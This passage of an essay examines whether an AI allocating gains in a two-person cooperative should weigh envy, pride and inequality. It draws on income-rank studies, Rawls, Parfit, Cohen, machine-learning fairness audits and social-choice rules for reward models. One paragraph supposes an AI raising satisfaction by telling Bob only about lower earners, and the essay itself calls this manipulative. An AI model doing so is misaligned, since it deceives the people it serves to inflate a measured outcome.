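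More recent research suggests that income rank may matter more than the size of the income gap. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) analysed survey answers from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, a person's rank in the national income distribution predicted well-being better than income itself or the distance to richer people. Holding income constant, moving from the lowest rank to the highest was associated with a 0.97-point increase in well-being on a scale from 0 to 10. But the association with rank was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted incomes for household size, and a survey like this can't show that rank causes the difference. *The Role of Proximity in Social Income Dynamic Comparisons* (Fonseca and Moro-Egido, 2025) found that comparisons affected well-being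 only when the income differences were substantial.

An experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, told randomly chosen mid-career Finns where they ranked within one of several groups. Learning their rank strongly affected their satisfaction with income and had a weaker effect on their satisfaction with life. The effect was largest for narrow groups and was not significant for national rank. Bob may therefore care more about the income of Alice, whom he sees every day, than about that of a stranger who earns ten times as much.

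Relative standing could matter even if inequality has no average effect on well-being. Nicolas Sommet and colleagues (2025) pooled 168 studies of more than 11 million people, and University of Lausanne's *Meta analysis challenges link between economic inequality and mental health* reports that the average effect of economic inequality on well-being was equivalent to zero. They compared more and less equal places, whereas Luttmer compared people whose neighbours earned different amounts. If only rank matters, a wider gap between rich and poor should not change the average, because each person still has the same number of people above and below them. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, adds that 80% of the studies had a high risk of bias and that the link with worse mental health appeared only in low-income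 samples.

Evidence on economic growth is also mixed. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) found that richer people are happier than poorer people, but that in rich countries between 2009 and 2019, income growth was not significantly linked to growth in happiness. Veblen would have expected this. In poor countries, however, growth was linked to greater happiness. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (Graafland, 2025), which covered 101 countries, found that relative income mattered less in rich countries, whereas Hirsch expected competition for position to matter more as countries became richer.

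### Rawls and Nozick on self-respect

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He first assumed that they felt no envy, partly because envy tends to make everyone worse off. After deriving his principles, he asked whether a society that followed them would arouse enough envy to undermine itself.

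At this second stage, Rawls allowed that envy is excusable when inequality damages someone's self-respect so badly that nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise. He defined self-respect as a person's sense that their life is worth living and that they can carry out their plans, and he considered it perhaps the most important of the goods that everyone needs. He thought hostile envy most likely when people doubt their own worth, when social life keeps reminding them of their position in humiliating ways, and when they see no constructive way to improve it. An AI could address some of these conditions without giving up the plan, for example by no longer displaying a league table of members' shares, or by offering Bob training that would let him reach 10 units too.

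Robert Nozick gave a rival account in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that self-esteem depends on comparison because we judge how well we do something by how well others do it. A man in a remote village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150 thinks he is excellent if his neighbours sink only one, until a professional player arrives. Nozick concluded that equalising incomes wouldn't end envy, since people would compare themselves on something else. He thought a society could better avoid large differences in self-esteem by having many measures of success and no agreement on which matter most.

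If Nozick is right, refusing the plan would deprive Bob and Alice of 6 units of well-being between them and might only shift the comparison from pay to something else. But Rawls also hoped that people would belong to many separate groups and find respect within them. The international survey by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues fits this shared idea. They found that the association between income rank and well-being was about 80% smaller in the countries with the most civic engagement, and over three times larger in the most materialistic countries than in the least.

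### How envy and pride can cancel

Suppose the AI does count these feelings. Let g be the gap between Alice's own well-being and Bob's. With E for Bob's envy and P for Alice's pride, the sum of their utilities is:

(w_Bob − E·g) + (w_Alice + P·g) = w_Bob + w_Alice + (P − E)·g

If E and P are equal, the last term is zero, and the AI ranks outcomes as if it had ignored both feelings, because Alice's pleasure in the gap offsets any misery it causes Bob. Counting standing can even work against equality. If Alice is prouder than Bob is envious, the AI would prefer the unequal plan to one that gave each of them 8 units.

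If Alice feels guilty about being ahead, her guilt also counts against the gap. If she loses G for each unit of the gap, the extra term becomes −(E + G)·g. Fehr and Schmidt's function describes this case, with α for E and β for G.

Survey data partly support the idea that envy and pride cancel out. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues estimated that comparisons with richer people weighed on average 1.55 times as much as comparisons with poorer people, but the two weights did not differ significantly in 55 of 88 countries. Luttmer found that neighbours' earnings had similar effects on people above and below the local average.

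In a larger group, whether equal envy and pride cancel depends on whom people compare themselves with. Suppose the cooperative has 20 members with 5 units each, and a plan gives Alice 10 and everyone else 6. Total own well-being rises by 24 units. If each member compares themselves with the average of the others, the shortfalls of the other 19 add up to 4 units, the same as Alice's lead, so equal envy and pride cancel. But if everyone else compares themselves with Alice, their shortfalls add up to 76 units, while her lead over the average is still 4. With E and P equal, the plan then lowers the total if they are above one third.

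### Rewards for envy

Suppose the AI could also choose a second plan that gives Bob 8 units and Alice 7. If it counted only each person's own well-being, it would choose the first plan, by 16 units to 15. But if Bob reports an E of 0.3 and nobody reports pride or guilt, the first plan's score falls to 14.8, and the AI chooses the second plan, which gives Bob 2 more units. Bob could report envy he doesn't feel, or he could make himself more envious by dwelling on Alice's success. Making himself envious is riskier, because he will actually suffer if the AI chooses the first plan anyway.

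This is an example of a wider problem. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) considers AI systems that follow the combined values of a society. Their designers have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and people can manipulate each step. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who disagrees, so that a system that follows the values of the living adopts the killer's. Baum doesn't discuss envy, but people could exploit it by milder means. A rival of Alice could stir up resentment among the other members, or a designer could write survey questions that encourage it.

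Defenders of counting relative standing can reply that people can exaggerate other things too. Bob could overstate how much he needs sleep, for example. Baum cites Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed in the 1970s that under common conditions a voting system can't remove the incentive to vote tactically. The AI could also estimate a typical E from population studies and apply it to everyone, so Bob would gain nothing by exaggerating. But the AI would then treat a generous person as envious, and a whole community could still become more envious over time.

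Baum also suggests aiming for happiness instead of following people's stated values. That would give Bob less reason to lie, but if he has cultivated real envy, his misery would still count. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good changes in values from bad ones, and that they can't derive it from the combined values. So those who would count relative standing may need a moral principle from outside the combined values, as Harsanyi did to exclude envy.

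An AI could also raise the total by changing whom people compare themselves with. If it told Bob only about members who earn less than he does, he might become more satisfied without being paid more. Luttmer notes that when rich and poor people live apart, they compare themselves with others like them, which reduces inequality in how well off they feel. Few people would call that a reason to separate them. The AI's selective reports would be manipulative because they would work only if Bob didn't know they were selective. But not every change of comparison is manipulative, since Bob might knowingly choose to join a choir and come to care less about Alice's salary.

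Finally, no policy can raise everyone's rank on a single scale, so an AI that tried to improve people's standing would have to move some people down to move others up. Frank's tax avoids this problem because it aims to reduce what people waste in competing, not to move everyone up. Having many measures of success, as Nozick describes, also helps because more people can be near the top of at least one. Bob could be the cooperative's best cook whatever Alice earns, though he may still care more about pay than about cooking.

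## The case that inequality is bad even when everyone gains

Suppose nobody in the cooperative minds the gap. Bob feels no envy, Alice takes no pride in being ahead, and Bob's 6 units already include any harm he suffers from falling behind. An AI that objected to inequality only because of people's feelings about relative standing would have no reason to hesitate over the plan. Some egalitarians would still hesitate, because they think inequality is bad or unjust whether or not it bothers anyone.

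In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two versions of this view. Telic egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to how an inequality came about, for example because someone divided shared goods unfairly. Parfit imagined two groups of people who don't know about each other because nobody has crossed the ocean between them. In one scenario, half the people have 100 units and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. Neither group can envy or dominate the other, and nobody did wrong in creating the gap, so anyone who prefers the second scenario because it is equal must be a telic egalitarian.

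A deontic egalitarian may see nothing to correct in an inequality that no one caused, such as when wind scatters resources unequally. But an AI that chooses a plan is responsible for the result. On one deontic view that Parfit describes, equality is the default, and anyone who distributes shared goods needs a reason to give some people more than others. The AI would then owe Bob a reason why Alice gets 10 units, and the fact that Bob gains too may be a good one.

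### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose the cooperative adopts the plan, and a fire then destroys 4 of Alice's 10 units, leaving her and Bob with 6 each. Parfit's objection to telic egalitarianism runs as follows:

1. Inequality is bad in itself.
2. If something is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one respect a change for the better, however it happens.
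3. The fire removed the inequality between Bob and Alice.
4. So the fire was in one respect a change for the better.
5. But the fire hurt Alice and helped nobody, so it was not a change for the better in any respect.

The last two lines contradict each other, and Parfit's critics of equality reject the first. Parfit also gave the starker example of blinding everyone who can see. A telic egalitarian who regrets natural inequalities must say that this would be in one way better, even though it would not help the blind. Parfit was much more sympathetic to a policy of transplanting one eye from each sighted newborn to a blind twin, because that would help someone.

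Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several. They can prefer a world where half the people have 199 units and half have 200 to one where everyone has 150, because the gain is large and the gap is tiny. They can also say that the fire made things worse overall. Parfit (2012) objected that a moral theory can reach the right overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. Campbell Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, pressed the critics to explain what they mean by "better in one respect".

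The overall verdict matters more for the AI's decision. Choosing 5 units each over 6 and 10 is a severe kind of levelling down, because both people lose. Pluralists who think levelling down always makes things worse overall must therefore favour the plan that gives 6 and 10.

Suppose we score each outcome as total well-being minus k times the gap. Equality then beats the plan only if k is above 1.5, the same threshold as for α + β in the sum of Fehr-Schmidt scores. But once k is above 1, each unit that Alice loses in the fire raises the score, because the total falls by 1 while the penalty for the gap falls by more than 1. Under this formula, anyone who rejects the plan because of the gap must also count the fire as an improvement. An egalitarian who gives the gap less weight would choose the plan over 5 units each but might prefer a third option. For example, if k is above one third, 7 units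 for Bob and 8 for Alice scores higher than 6 and 10.

### Can an outcome be worse if it is worse for nobody?

The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects the fifth line of the argument. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he traces its appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan. According to Roger Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, the Slogan is that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect.

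Temkin argues that the Slogan would rule out much more than equality. Many people think it is good that a murderer receives a deserved punishment, even if nobody benefits. The Slogan also has trouble with choices that affect who will exist. A policy that ruins the climate may also change which people are born, so the people who live in the ruined climate can't say they would have been better off without the policy.

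*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) defends the Slogan, arguing that it can accommodate freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights. A different objection, from a commentary on Mises Wire, is that Temkin hasn't shown that the levelling-down objection depends on the Slogan. Even if some things can be good without being good for anyone, equality may not be one of them. This is a fair reply, because people don't need a general theory of what makes outcomes better to find it absurd to see anything good in mass blindness.

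As Hausman (2014) notes, Temkin considers inequality bad only when people don't deserve it. If Alice gets 10 units because she worked twice as hard as Bob, Temkin might not object to the gap. An AI that followed this view would have to judge what each member deserved.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit offered an alternative, now called prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It doesn't treat gaps between people as bad. Parfit compared being worse off to living high on a mountain, where people find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

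A prioritarian can score an outcome by applying a function to each person's well-being and adding up the results. The function always rises with well-being, but more and more slowly. If it is the square root, the plan scores higher than equality, and the fire lowers the plan's score from about 5.6 to about 4.9. The formula has no term for the gap, so on this view the fire isn't an improvement in any respect, and the levelling-down objection doesn't apply.

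Prioritarians can still prefer an outcome with a smaller total if the worse off do better in it. If they add up the square roots of each person's well-being, they would choose 7.9 units each over the plan, although total well-being is 0.2 units lower. If they used a function that gives more priority to the worse off, such as −1 divided by well-being, they would prefer any equal outcome above 7.5 units each.

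Risk causes a problem for this view. Suppose Alice is the only person affected by a choice between 4 units of well-being for certain and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. The square-root formula ranks the certain option higher, by 2 to about 1.6. But the toss gives her 5 units on average, so she will prefer it if she judges gambles by average well-being. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve pressed a similar objection in 2009. Prioritarianism satisfies the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain, but it can conflict with the version for risky prospects that Harsanyi's theorem assumes.

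### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Many people also care about things other than well-being, such as whether a punishment fits the crime or whether a procedure was honest. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2001) proved, in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, that giving weight to such things can mean favoring a policy that makes everyone worse off.

Let F be a function that gives every possible state of the world a score. F is welfarist if the score depends only on people's utilities, and non-welfarist otherwise. The proof assumes that there is some good that everyone wants more of, and that F is continuous in that good, so a tiny extra amount changes the score only slightly.

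If F is non-welfarist, there must be two states, x and y, that F scores differently even though each person has the same utility in both. Suppose F(x) is higher than F(y), and let y′ be y with a tiny amount of the good added for everyone. By continuity, we can make the amount so small that F(x) is still higher than F(y′). Each person was as well off in y as in x, so everyone is better off in y′ than in x. F therefore ranks x above a state that everyone prefers.

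Suppose Bob and Alice can end up with 6 and 10 units of well-being either because Alice won a fair coin toss or because she secretly rigged it. An AI scores outcomes by total well-being and adds 1 point for an honest procedure, so the honest outcome scores 17. If rigging the toss also gave each of them an extra 0.1 units, the rigged outcome would score 16.2. The AI would choose the honest outcome, although both would be better off with the rigged one.

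The theorem doesn't affect every egalitarian. If utility means a person's own well-being, the formula that subtracts k times the gap is welfarist, and it respects the Pareto principle whenever k is below 1. Prioritarianism is also welfarist. The theorem does apply to people who rank outcomes partly by how a gap arose or whether anyone deserved it.

They could reject the Pareto principle and accept that fairness is sometimes worth a small loss to everyone. This is harder to defend if utility measures overall preference, because Bob's and Alice's utilities then already include how much they care about honesty. The AI would be making both of them worse off for a fairness that neither thinks is worth the loss.

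Another way out is to reject continuity and use fairness only to break ties between outcomes with equal well-being scores. Fairness would then never make everyone worse off, but it would hardly ever affect a decision. A more natural reply for deontic egalitarians is to treat fairness as a limit on how the AI may act instead of a feature that makes outcomes better. The AI could then refuse to rig the toss without claiming that the honest outcome is better, though Bob and Alice would still each miss out on 0.1 units.

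Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected in 2003 that welfarism, as theorists usually define it, also requires every society to use the same function of people's utilities, and that the theorem supports this requirement only with further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that they agreed but considered the point irrelevant to their aim, because familiar principles of fairness already depend on information other than utilities within a single society.

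### Was a more equal gain available?

An egalitarian can accept the Pareto principle and still object to the usual defence of the plan, which is that the inequality is just because both people gain by moving from 5 units each to 6 and 10. The philosopher G. A. Cohen criticised this argument in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) and earlier essays, aiming mainly at Rawls, who allowed inequalities that benefit the worst off. Cohen asked why people couldn't share the larger gain equally. If 8 units each is possible, it is better for both than 5 each and better for Bob than the plan.

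Sometimes a gain can't be shared equally. A medical treatment might work only for Alice, and nobody can give part of her recovery to Bob. But often the inequality is necessary only because a talented person chooses not to do the extra work without a larger reward, as when Alice won't work for less than 10 units.

Cohen compared this to a kidnapper's argument that children should be with their parents, that these parents won't get their child back unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend could give the parents this argument as advice, but the kidnapper can't decently offer it as a justification, because he is the one refusing to return the child without payment. Similarly, Alice can't justify her larger share to Bob just by saying that she would refuse to work without it.

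Cohen also thought people were inconsistent when they started from equality because nobody deserves more for being born talented, but then accepted as just a result in which Alice used her talent to bargain for more.

This doesn't mean the cooperative should turn the plan down. Cohen accepted that paying Alice more could be sensible if she won't change her mind, and he allowed people some freedom to pursue their own interests. Extra pay for unpleasant work may not create inequality in well-being, because it only makes up for the burden. Critics worry that asking Alice to work for an equal share interferes with her freedom to choose her job. Cohen replied that people could act on a shared sense of fairness without anyone forcing them.

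That worry has less force when the gains come from the AI's own work, because the AI doesn't need Alice to get more in order to do the work. Before it presents 6 and 10 as the only alternative to 5 each, it could search for a plan closer to 8 each. If it drew up only one plan, nobody knows whether the gap was necessary.

### When a gap gives one person power over another

Relational egalitarians care mainly about whether people can live together as equals. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians had focused too much on compensating people for bad luck and too little on ending oppression. In *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), T. M. Scanlon gave several objections to inequality, including that it can give some people too much control over others' lives and that it can mark people as inferior.

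Suppose Alice uses her extra pay to buy the building where Bob lives. He earns more than before, but he avoids disagreeing with her at meetings for fear that she will raise his rent. If she also funds candidates for the cooperative's board, he loses some of his influence over its decisions. Bob may therefore be worse off overall despite his raise, even if he feels no envy.

This argument largely avoids the levelling-down objection. If Alice lost the money she used to buy the building, Bob could benefit by regaining his independence, even if none of the money went to him. But Parfit pointed out that similar arguments show only that inequality has bad effects, not that it is bad in itself. If Alice spent her gains on longer holidays, a relational egalitarian might have no objection. The cooperative could also prevent the harm without rejecting the plan, for example by limiting campaign donations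 or protecting tenants from sudden rent increases.

Equal shares don't guarantee equal status either. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, 2023) discusses the city of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. The closure denied access to Black and white residents equally, but it still expressed contempt for Black residents. In Benton County, Oregon, by contrast, officials temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. That was also levelling down, but it supported same-sex couples' claim to equal status.

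### Levelling down in machine learning

Mittelstadt and colleagues focused mainly on classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk". Developers often try to make a classifier fair by requiring that some rate be equal across groups, such as the share of cancers it detects.

In one hypothetical case, a system that predicts lung cancer misses it at a higher rate in Black patients than in white patients. Developers could move some borderline Black patients from low risk to high risk, which would catch more cancers but cause some false alarms. If a gap remained, they could close it by moving white patients from high risk to low risk. That would make the rates equal, but doctors would miss more cancers in white patients and no Black patient would benefit.

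Fairness software tends to produce this result because it usually searches for the most accurate classifier that meets the fairness requirement. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some, so the software raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both.

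Since one group gained, these tests alone don't show that the other group's loss was pointless. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore tried setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. On census income data, this raised the rate of positive predictions for women to match the rate for men without lowering the men's rate. Overall accuracy was lower than standard methods achieve at the same level of equality. A minimum rate also can't create more of something scarce. A hospital can screen more patients if it has the staff, but a company with ten jobs can't hire more than ten people, however many its classifier recommends.

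An earlier study, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022), found a worse pattern in image recognition. Existing fairness methods, tested on photographs of celebrities, reduced accuracy for every group, including the worst-off. Large models fit their training images almost perfectly, so there is little unfairness to correct during training. Accuracy gaps between groups appear on new images, and the methods narrowed them mostly by making the models less accurate.

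Zietlow and colleagues got better results by generating extra training images. In a test with four groups, this raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with two groups, accuracy rose slightly overall and for the worst-off group. But the gap between the groups in how often the model detected a feature that was present widened from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. A developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected a change that made the model more accurate for the worst-off group.

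### Fairness without unnecessary losses

Levelling down also happens outside the laboratory. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta introduced a system to balance the audiences for housing ads by sex and race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 paired tests of ads with and without it. The system made the audiences more balanced, but the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups being compared saw it less.

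Imana and colleagues then divided each ad's budget equally among four groups defined by race and sex. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. As in Cohen's criticism, a better option existed, so fairness did not require the losses.

Some striking results come from settings that a careful developer would reject. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested a method that equalises error rates by using different cut-offs for different groups. On US census data, it reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-off subgroup. Of the cases in which it narrowed a gap by race or sex, only 1.7% kept accuracy within one percentage point of the ordinary model's accuracy. In those cases, Tomar couldn't distinguish the harm to subgroups from random variation.

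Other researchers have tried to rule out levelling down from the start. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes requiring equal expected benefits for each group, provided that no group is worse off than it would be without a fairness requirement. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) gives different groups different models. In its main tests, every group did at least as well with its own model as with a shared model or another group's model.

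*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decisions such as lending, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It gives a test for whether an algorithm can be improved. If it can, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and it doesn't require data on which group anyone belongs to.

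However, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that methods designed to help the worst-off group only sometimes make results more equal. A developer who uses them may still have to decide whether to give up some gains to reduce the remaining inequality.

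## The case for accepting gains but dividing them fairly

Suppose the AI looks for alternatives to the cooperative's plan, as Cohen's criticism suggests it should, and finds two. Bob and Alice each have 5 units of own well-being now. The original plan, X, would give Bob 6 and Alice 10. Option Y would give them 6.5 and 7.5, and option Z would give them 5.5 and 12. Both people gain under all three, so someone who thinks an AI should accept gains for everyone will want it to choose one of them. But the Pareto principle doesn't determine which, because switching from any one to another would make either Bob or Alice worse off, so the AI also needs a rule for dividing gains.

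### Three rules, three answers

| Option | Bob | Alice | Sum | Lowest | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| X | 6 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Y | 6.5 | 7.5 | 14 | 6.5 | 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 |
| Z | 5.5 | 12 | 17.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 |

The utilitarian sum, which Harsanyi's theorem supports, is highest for Z. It counts a unit the same whoever receives it, and compared with X, Z gives Alice 2 more units and Bob half a unit less. The usual objection is that maximizing the sum can give almost everything to whoever gains most easily, as happens under Z, where Alice gets 93% of the total gain.

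Maximin ranks options only by how well off the worst-off person is, so it selects Y. Taken literally, it ranks Y equal to an option that gives Bob 6.5 units and Alice 9, even though Alice would be better off under that option. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and so on. Rawls's difference principle, the best-known rule of this kind, allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls intended it for a society's basic institutions and measured advantage by goods such as income and wealth, so applying it to the well-being of two people in a cooperative extends it beyond its intended use. Maximin can also give up a large gain for one person to secure a small gain for another. For example, it would choose 6.5 units each over 6.4 for Bob and 100 for Alice.

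The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. It multiplies together each person's gain over what they would have without an agreement, which here is 5 units each, so it is zero if anyone gains nothing. The product is highest for X. Whether it rises or falls depends on the proportional change in each person's gain. Moving from Y to X cuts Bob's gain by a third but doubles Alice's, so the product rises. Moving from X to Z halves Bob's gain and raises Alice's by only 40%, so the product falls.

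The Nash product is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to compare Bob's units with Alice's. If we measured Bob's well-being on a scale with ten times as many units, the sum would be highest for Y instead of Z, but the product would still be highest for X. But the product ignores how badly each person needs the gain, and it depends heavily on the baseline, which a later section discusses.

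*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) places the three rules on one scale of aversion to inequality. The sum has none, maximin has unlimited aversion, and the Nash product lies in between. The paper calls the Nash product "contractualist", meaning that it approximates what the people affected would agree to.

### When Alice can share her gain

The rules disagree much less if Alice can pass some of her gain to Bob. If she can do so without loss, she could start from Z and give him 1.5 units, leaving him with 7 and herself with 10.5, which is better for both than X or Y. The AI should then create the largest total before addressing how to divide it. Maximin and the Nash product would both divide Z into 8.75 units each, while the sum would be the same under any division.

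In practice, some of what one person gives up may never reach the other. The economist Arthur Okun compared this to carrying water in a leaky bucket. Here, some transfer from Z still leaves both Alice and Bob better off than X does, as long as more than a quarter of what Alice gives reaches Bob.

Transfers can also overcome Bob's dislike of being behind. Suppose Bob and Alice have Fehr-Schmidt preferences with α = 0.467 and β = 0.331, figures based on the experiments in the next section. Bob's score for X is 6 − 0.467 × 4, or about 4.13. That is less than the 5 he gets from equality, so he turns X down. Each unit Alice gives him adds a unit to his share and narrows the gap by two, which raises his score by 1.934. A transfer of about 0.45 units is therefore enough for him to accept, leaving him with 6.45 units and Alice with 9.55.

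Alice still gains a great deal, with a score of about 8.52, compared with 5 under equality and 8.68 under X without the transfer. Giving up 0.45 units lowers her score by only 0.15, because she dislikes the gap too. But the transfer leaves Bob barely better off than he was by his own reckoning, so a fair rule might require a larger one. If the AI maximised the product of the gains in their scores, it would transfer 2 units and leave them with 8 each.

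*Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) identifies a general condition under which such a division exists. The condition is that whenever some of every good is added to any allocation, the extra goods can be handed out, taking nothing from anyone, so that everyone is better off by their overall preferences. Fehr-Schmidt preferences meet this condition in Bob and Alice's case, because giving both the same extra well-being leaves the gap between them unchanged.

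If the condition holds, any outcome that is efficient by overall preference is also efficient by own well-being. So if a group could raise everyone's own well-being and hasn't, some way of dividing the gain would satisfy all of them, including the envious, but not every division would. Bob, for example, rejects X but would accept it with a transfer.

The condition fails when people are spiteful enough. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to their own well-being minus twice the other's. For both to welcome some extra well-being, Bob's share would have to be more than twice Alice's, and hers more than twice his, which is impossible. Even throwing everything away can then count as efficient by overall preference, because neither can be made happier without upsetting the other.

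Even when a good division exists, people may not reach it by themselves. Suppose Bob has nothing and two richer people have one unit each. Each values a unit for Bob at two thirds of a unit for themselves. Neither will give alone, since they would lose one unit and gain the equivalent of only two thirds. If both give, Bob has two units, which each giver values at 1⅓ units of their own. An AI acting for all three could propose the joint gift.

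### When she can't

Some gains can't be transferred. If Alice's extra units come from a treatment that restores her hearing, she can't give Bob part of her hearing. She might compensate him with money or time, and an AI that makes many decisions for the same people could favour Bob in the next one. If neither is possible and X is the only alternative to the present, all three rules favour X when applied to each person's own well-being.

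They may not if the AI applies them to overall preference. With the same α and β, and no transfers, the scores are:

| Option | Bob's score | Alice's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| X | 4.13 | 8.68 | 12.81 |
| Y | 6.03 | 7.17 | 13.20 |
| Z | 2.46 | 9.85 | 12.31 |

Now all three rules select Y, so the choice of measure matters more than the choice of rule. But if Y weren't available, the rules would disagree again. The sum would still favour X over the present situation. Maximin would rule X out, and so would a Nash bargain, because Bob's score would fall below what he has without an agreement.

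Using overall preference in the Nash product therefore gives Bob a veto he lacks under the sum. It also gives him a reason to exaggerate, since claiming any α above 0.25 lets him block X. Someone who likes the Nash product but doesn't want envy to block gains should measure those gains by each person's own well-being.

### Shares that nobody would swap

Another test of fairness is whether a division is envy-free, meaning that no one would rather have someone else's share than their own. Bob, for example, compares what is in Alice's share with what is in his. The test uses no well-being scores, so it doesn't matter how happy Alice's share makes her or whether Bob feels envy.

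Suppose Alice gets her 10 units from time in a recording studio and Bob gets his 6 from time in a workshop. If the studio time would give Bob only 4 units, the division is envy-free because he prefers his workshop time, even if he resents Alice's happiness. Weekly pay of $600 for Bob and $1,000 for Alice is not envy-free, even if he is happy for her, because he would rather have $1,000. When only money is being divided, an envy-free division must give everyone the same amount.

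When there are several goods, splitting each one equally is envy-free but often wasteful. Suppose the cooperative has 12 hours of workshop time and 12 hours of the AI's time to divide. Bob gets 2 units from each workshop hour and 1 from each AI hour, and for Alice it is the other way round. If each takes half of both, each gets 18 units. They can do better with a market in which everyone has the same budget. If each has 120 tokens and every hour costs 10, Bob buys all the workshop time, Alice buys all the AI time, and each gets 24 units.

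The result is envy-free because either of them could have bought the other's share and chose not to. It is also efficient. Suppose another division were better for Bob and no worse for Alice. Bob's new share would have to cost more than 120 tokens, or he would have bought it already. Alice's would have to cost at least 120, or she could have bought it and had tokens left to buy more. Together the two shares would cost more than 240 tokens, which is impossible because all 24 hours cost exactly 240.

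Equal budgets also prevent an unfairness that people can miss when they compare only shares. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe Adam, who is allergic to apples and buys pears, and Eve, who could afford things Adam would love but spends her money on apples. Adam doesn't want Eve's apples, so he doesn't envy her share, but he does want her budget because it would buy him more pears.

This approach has limits. Two people can't divide a single flat, so the one who misses out may envy the other unless money or a lottery makes up for it. Giving everyone an equal budget also assumes that they have an equal claim to the goods, which Alice might dispute if she made most of them. Someone who needs expensive equipment to get around can do badly with the same budget as everyone else.

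In the example, the market also maximises the Nash product, which is the product of Bob's and Alice's units when the baseline is no hours for either. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that this holds generally when goods are divisible and people's satisfaction rises in proportion to what they receive.

### The voting rule inside AI training

Developers rarely choose between these rules explicitly when they train a language model on people's ratings. They usually pool many people's comparisons of paired answers and fit a reward model to them, which gives each answer a single score.

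The pooling works like the Borda count, an old voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model would rank answers by their Borda scores if it had unlimited data and could give every answer its own score. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The usual fitting method adjusts the model's scores until each answer's predicted win rate matches its actual win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, answers that win more often get higher scores.

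The Borda count gives an option one point for each other option it beats in each person's ranking. If Bob and Alice judge by their own well-being, Bob ranks the options Y, X, Z, then the present, and Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, then the present. X, Y and Z get four points each and the present gets none. The count therefore favours taking a gain but doesn't separate the three, because it uses only the order of each person's ranking and not how much they gain. If Bob's envy affects his answers, he ranks the options Y, the present, X, Z. Y then wins with four points, while X and Z get three each.

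The outcome can also depend on which options people compare. In the example where Bob feels no envy, adding a copy of Z that is very slightly worse for both people gives Z six wins, against five for X and five for Y. Adding a slightly worse copy of Y instead would make Y the winner. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a natural problem for language models, which often generate many versions of the same answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

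Pooling can also hide how evenly people benefit. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but the Nash product is higher for the first. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same in the data as one split between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to apply any of these rules.

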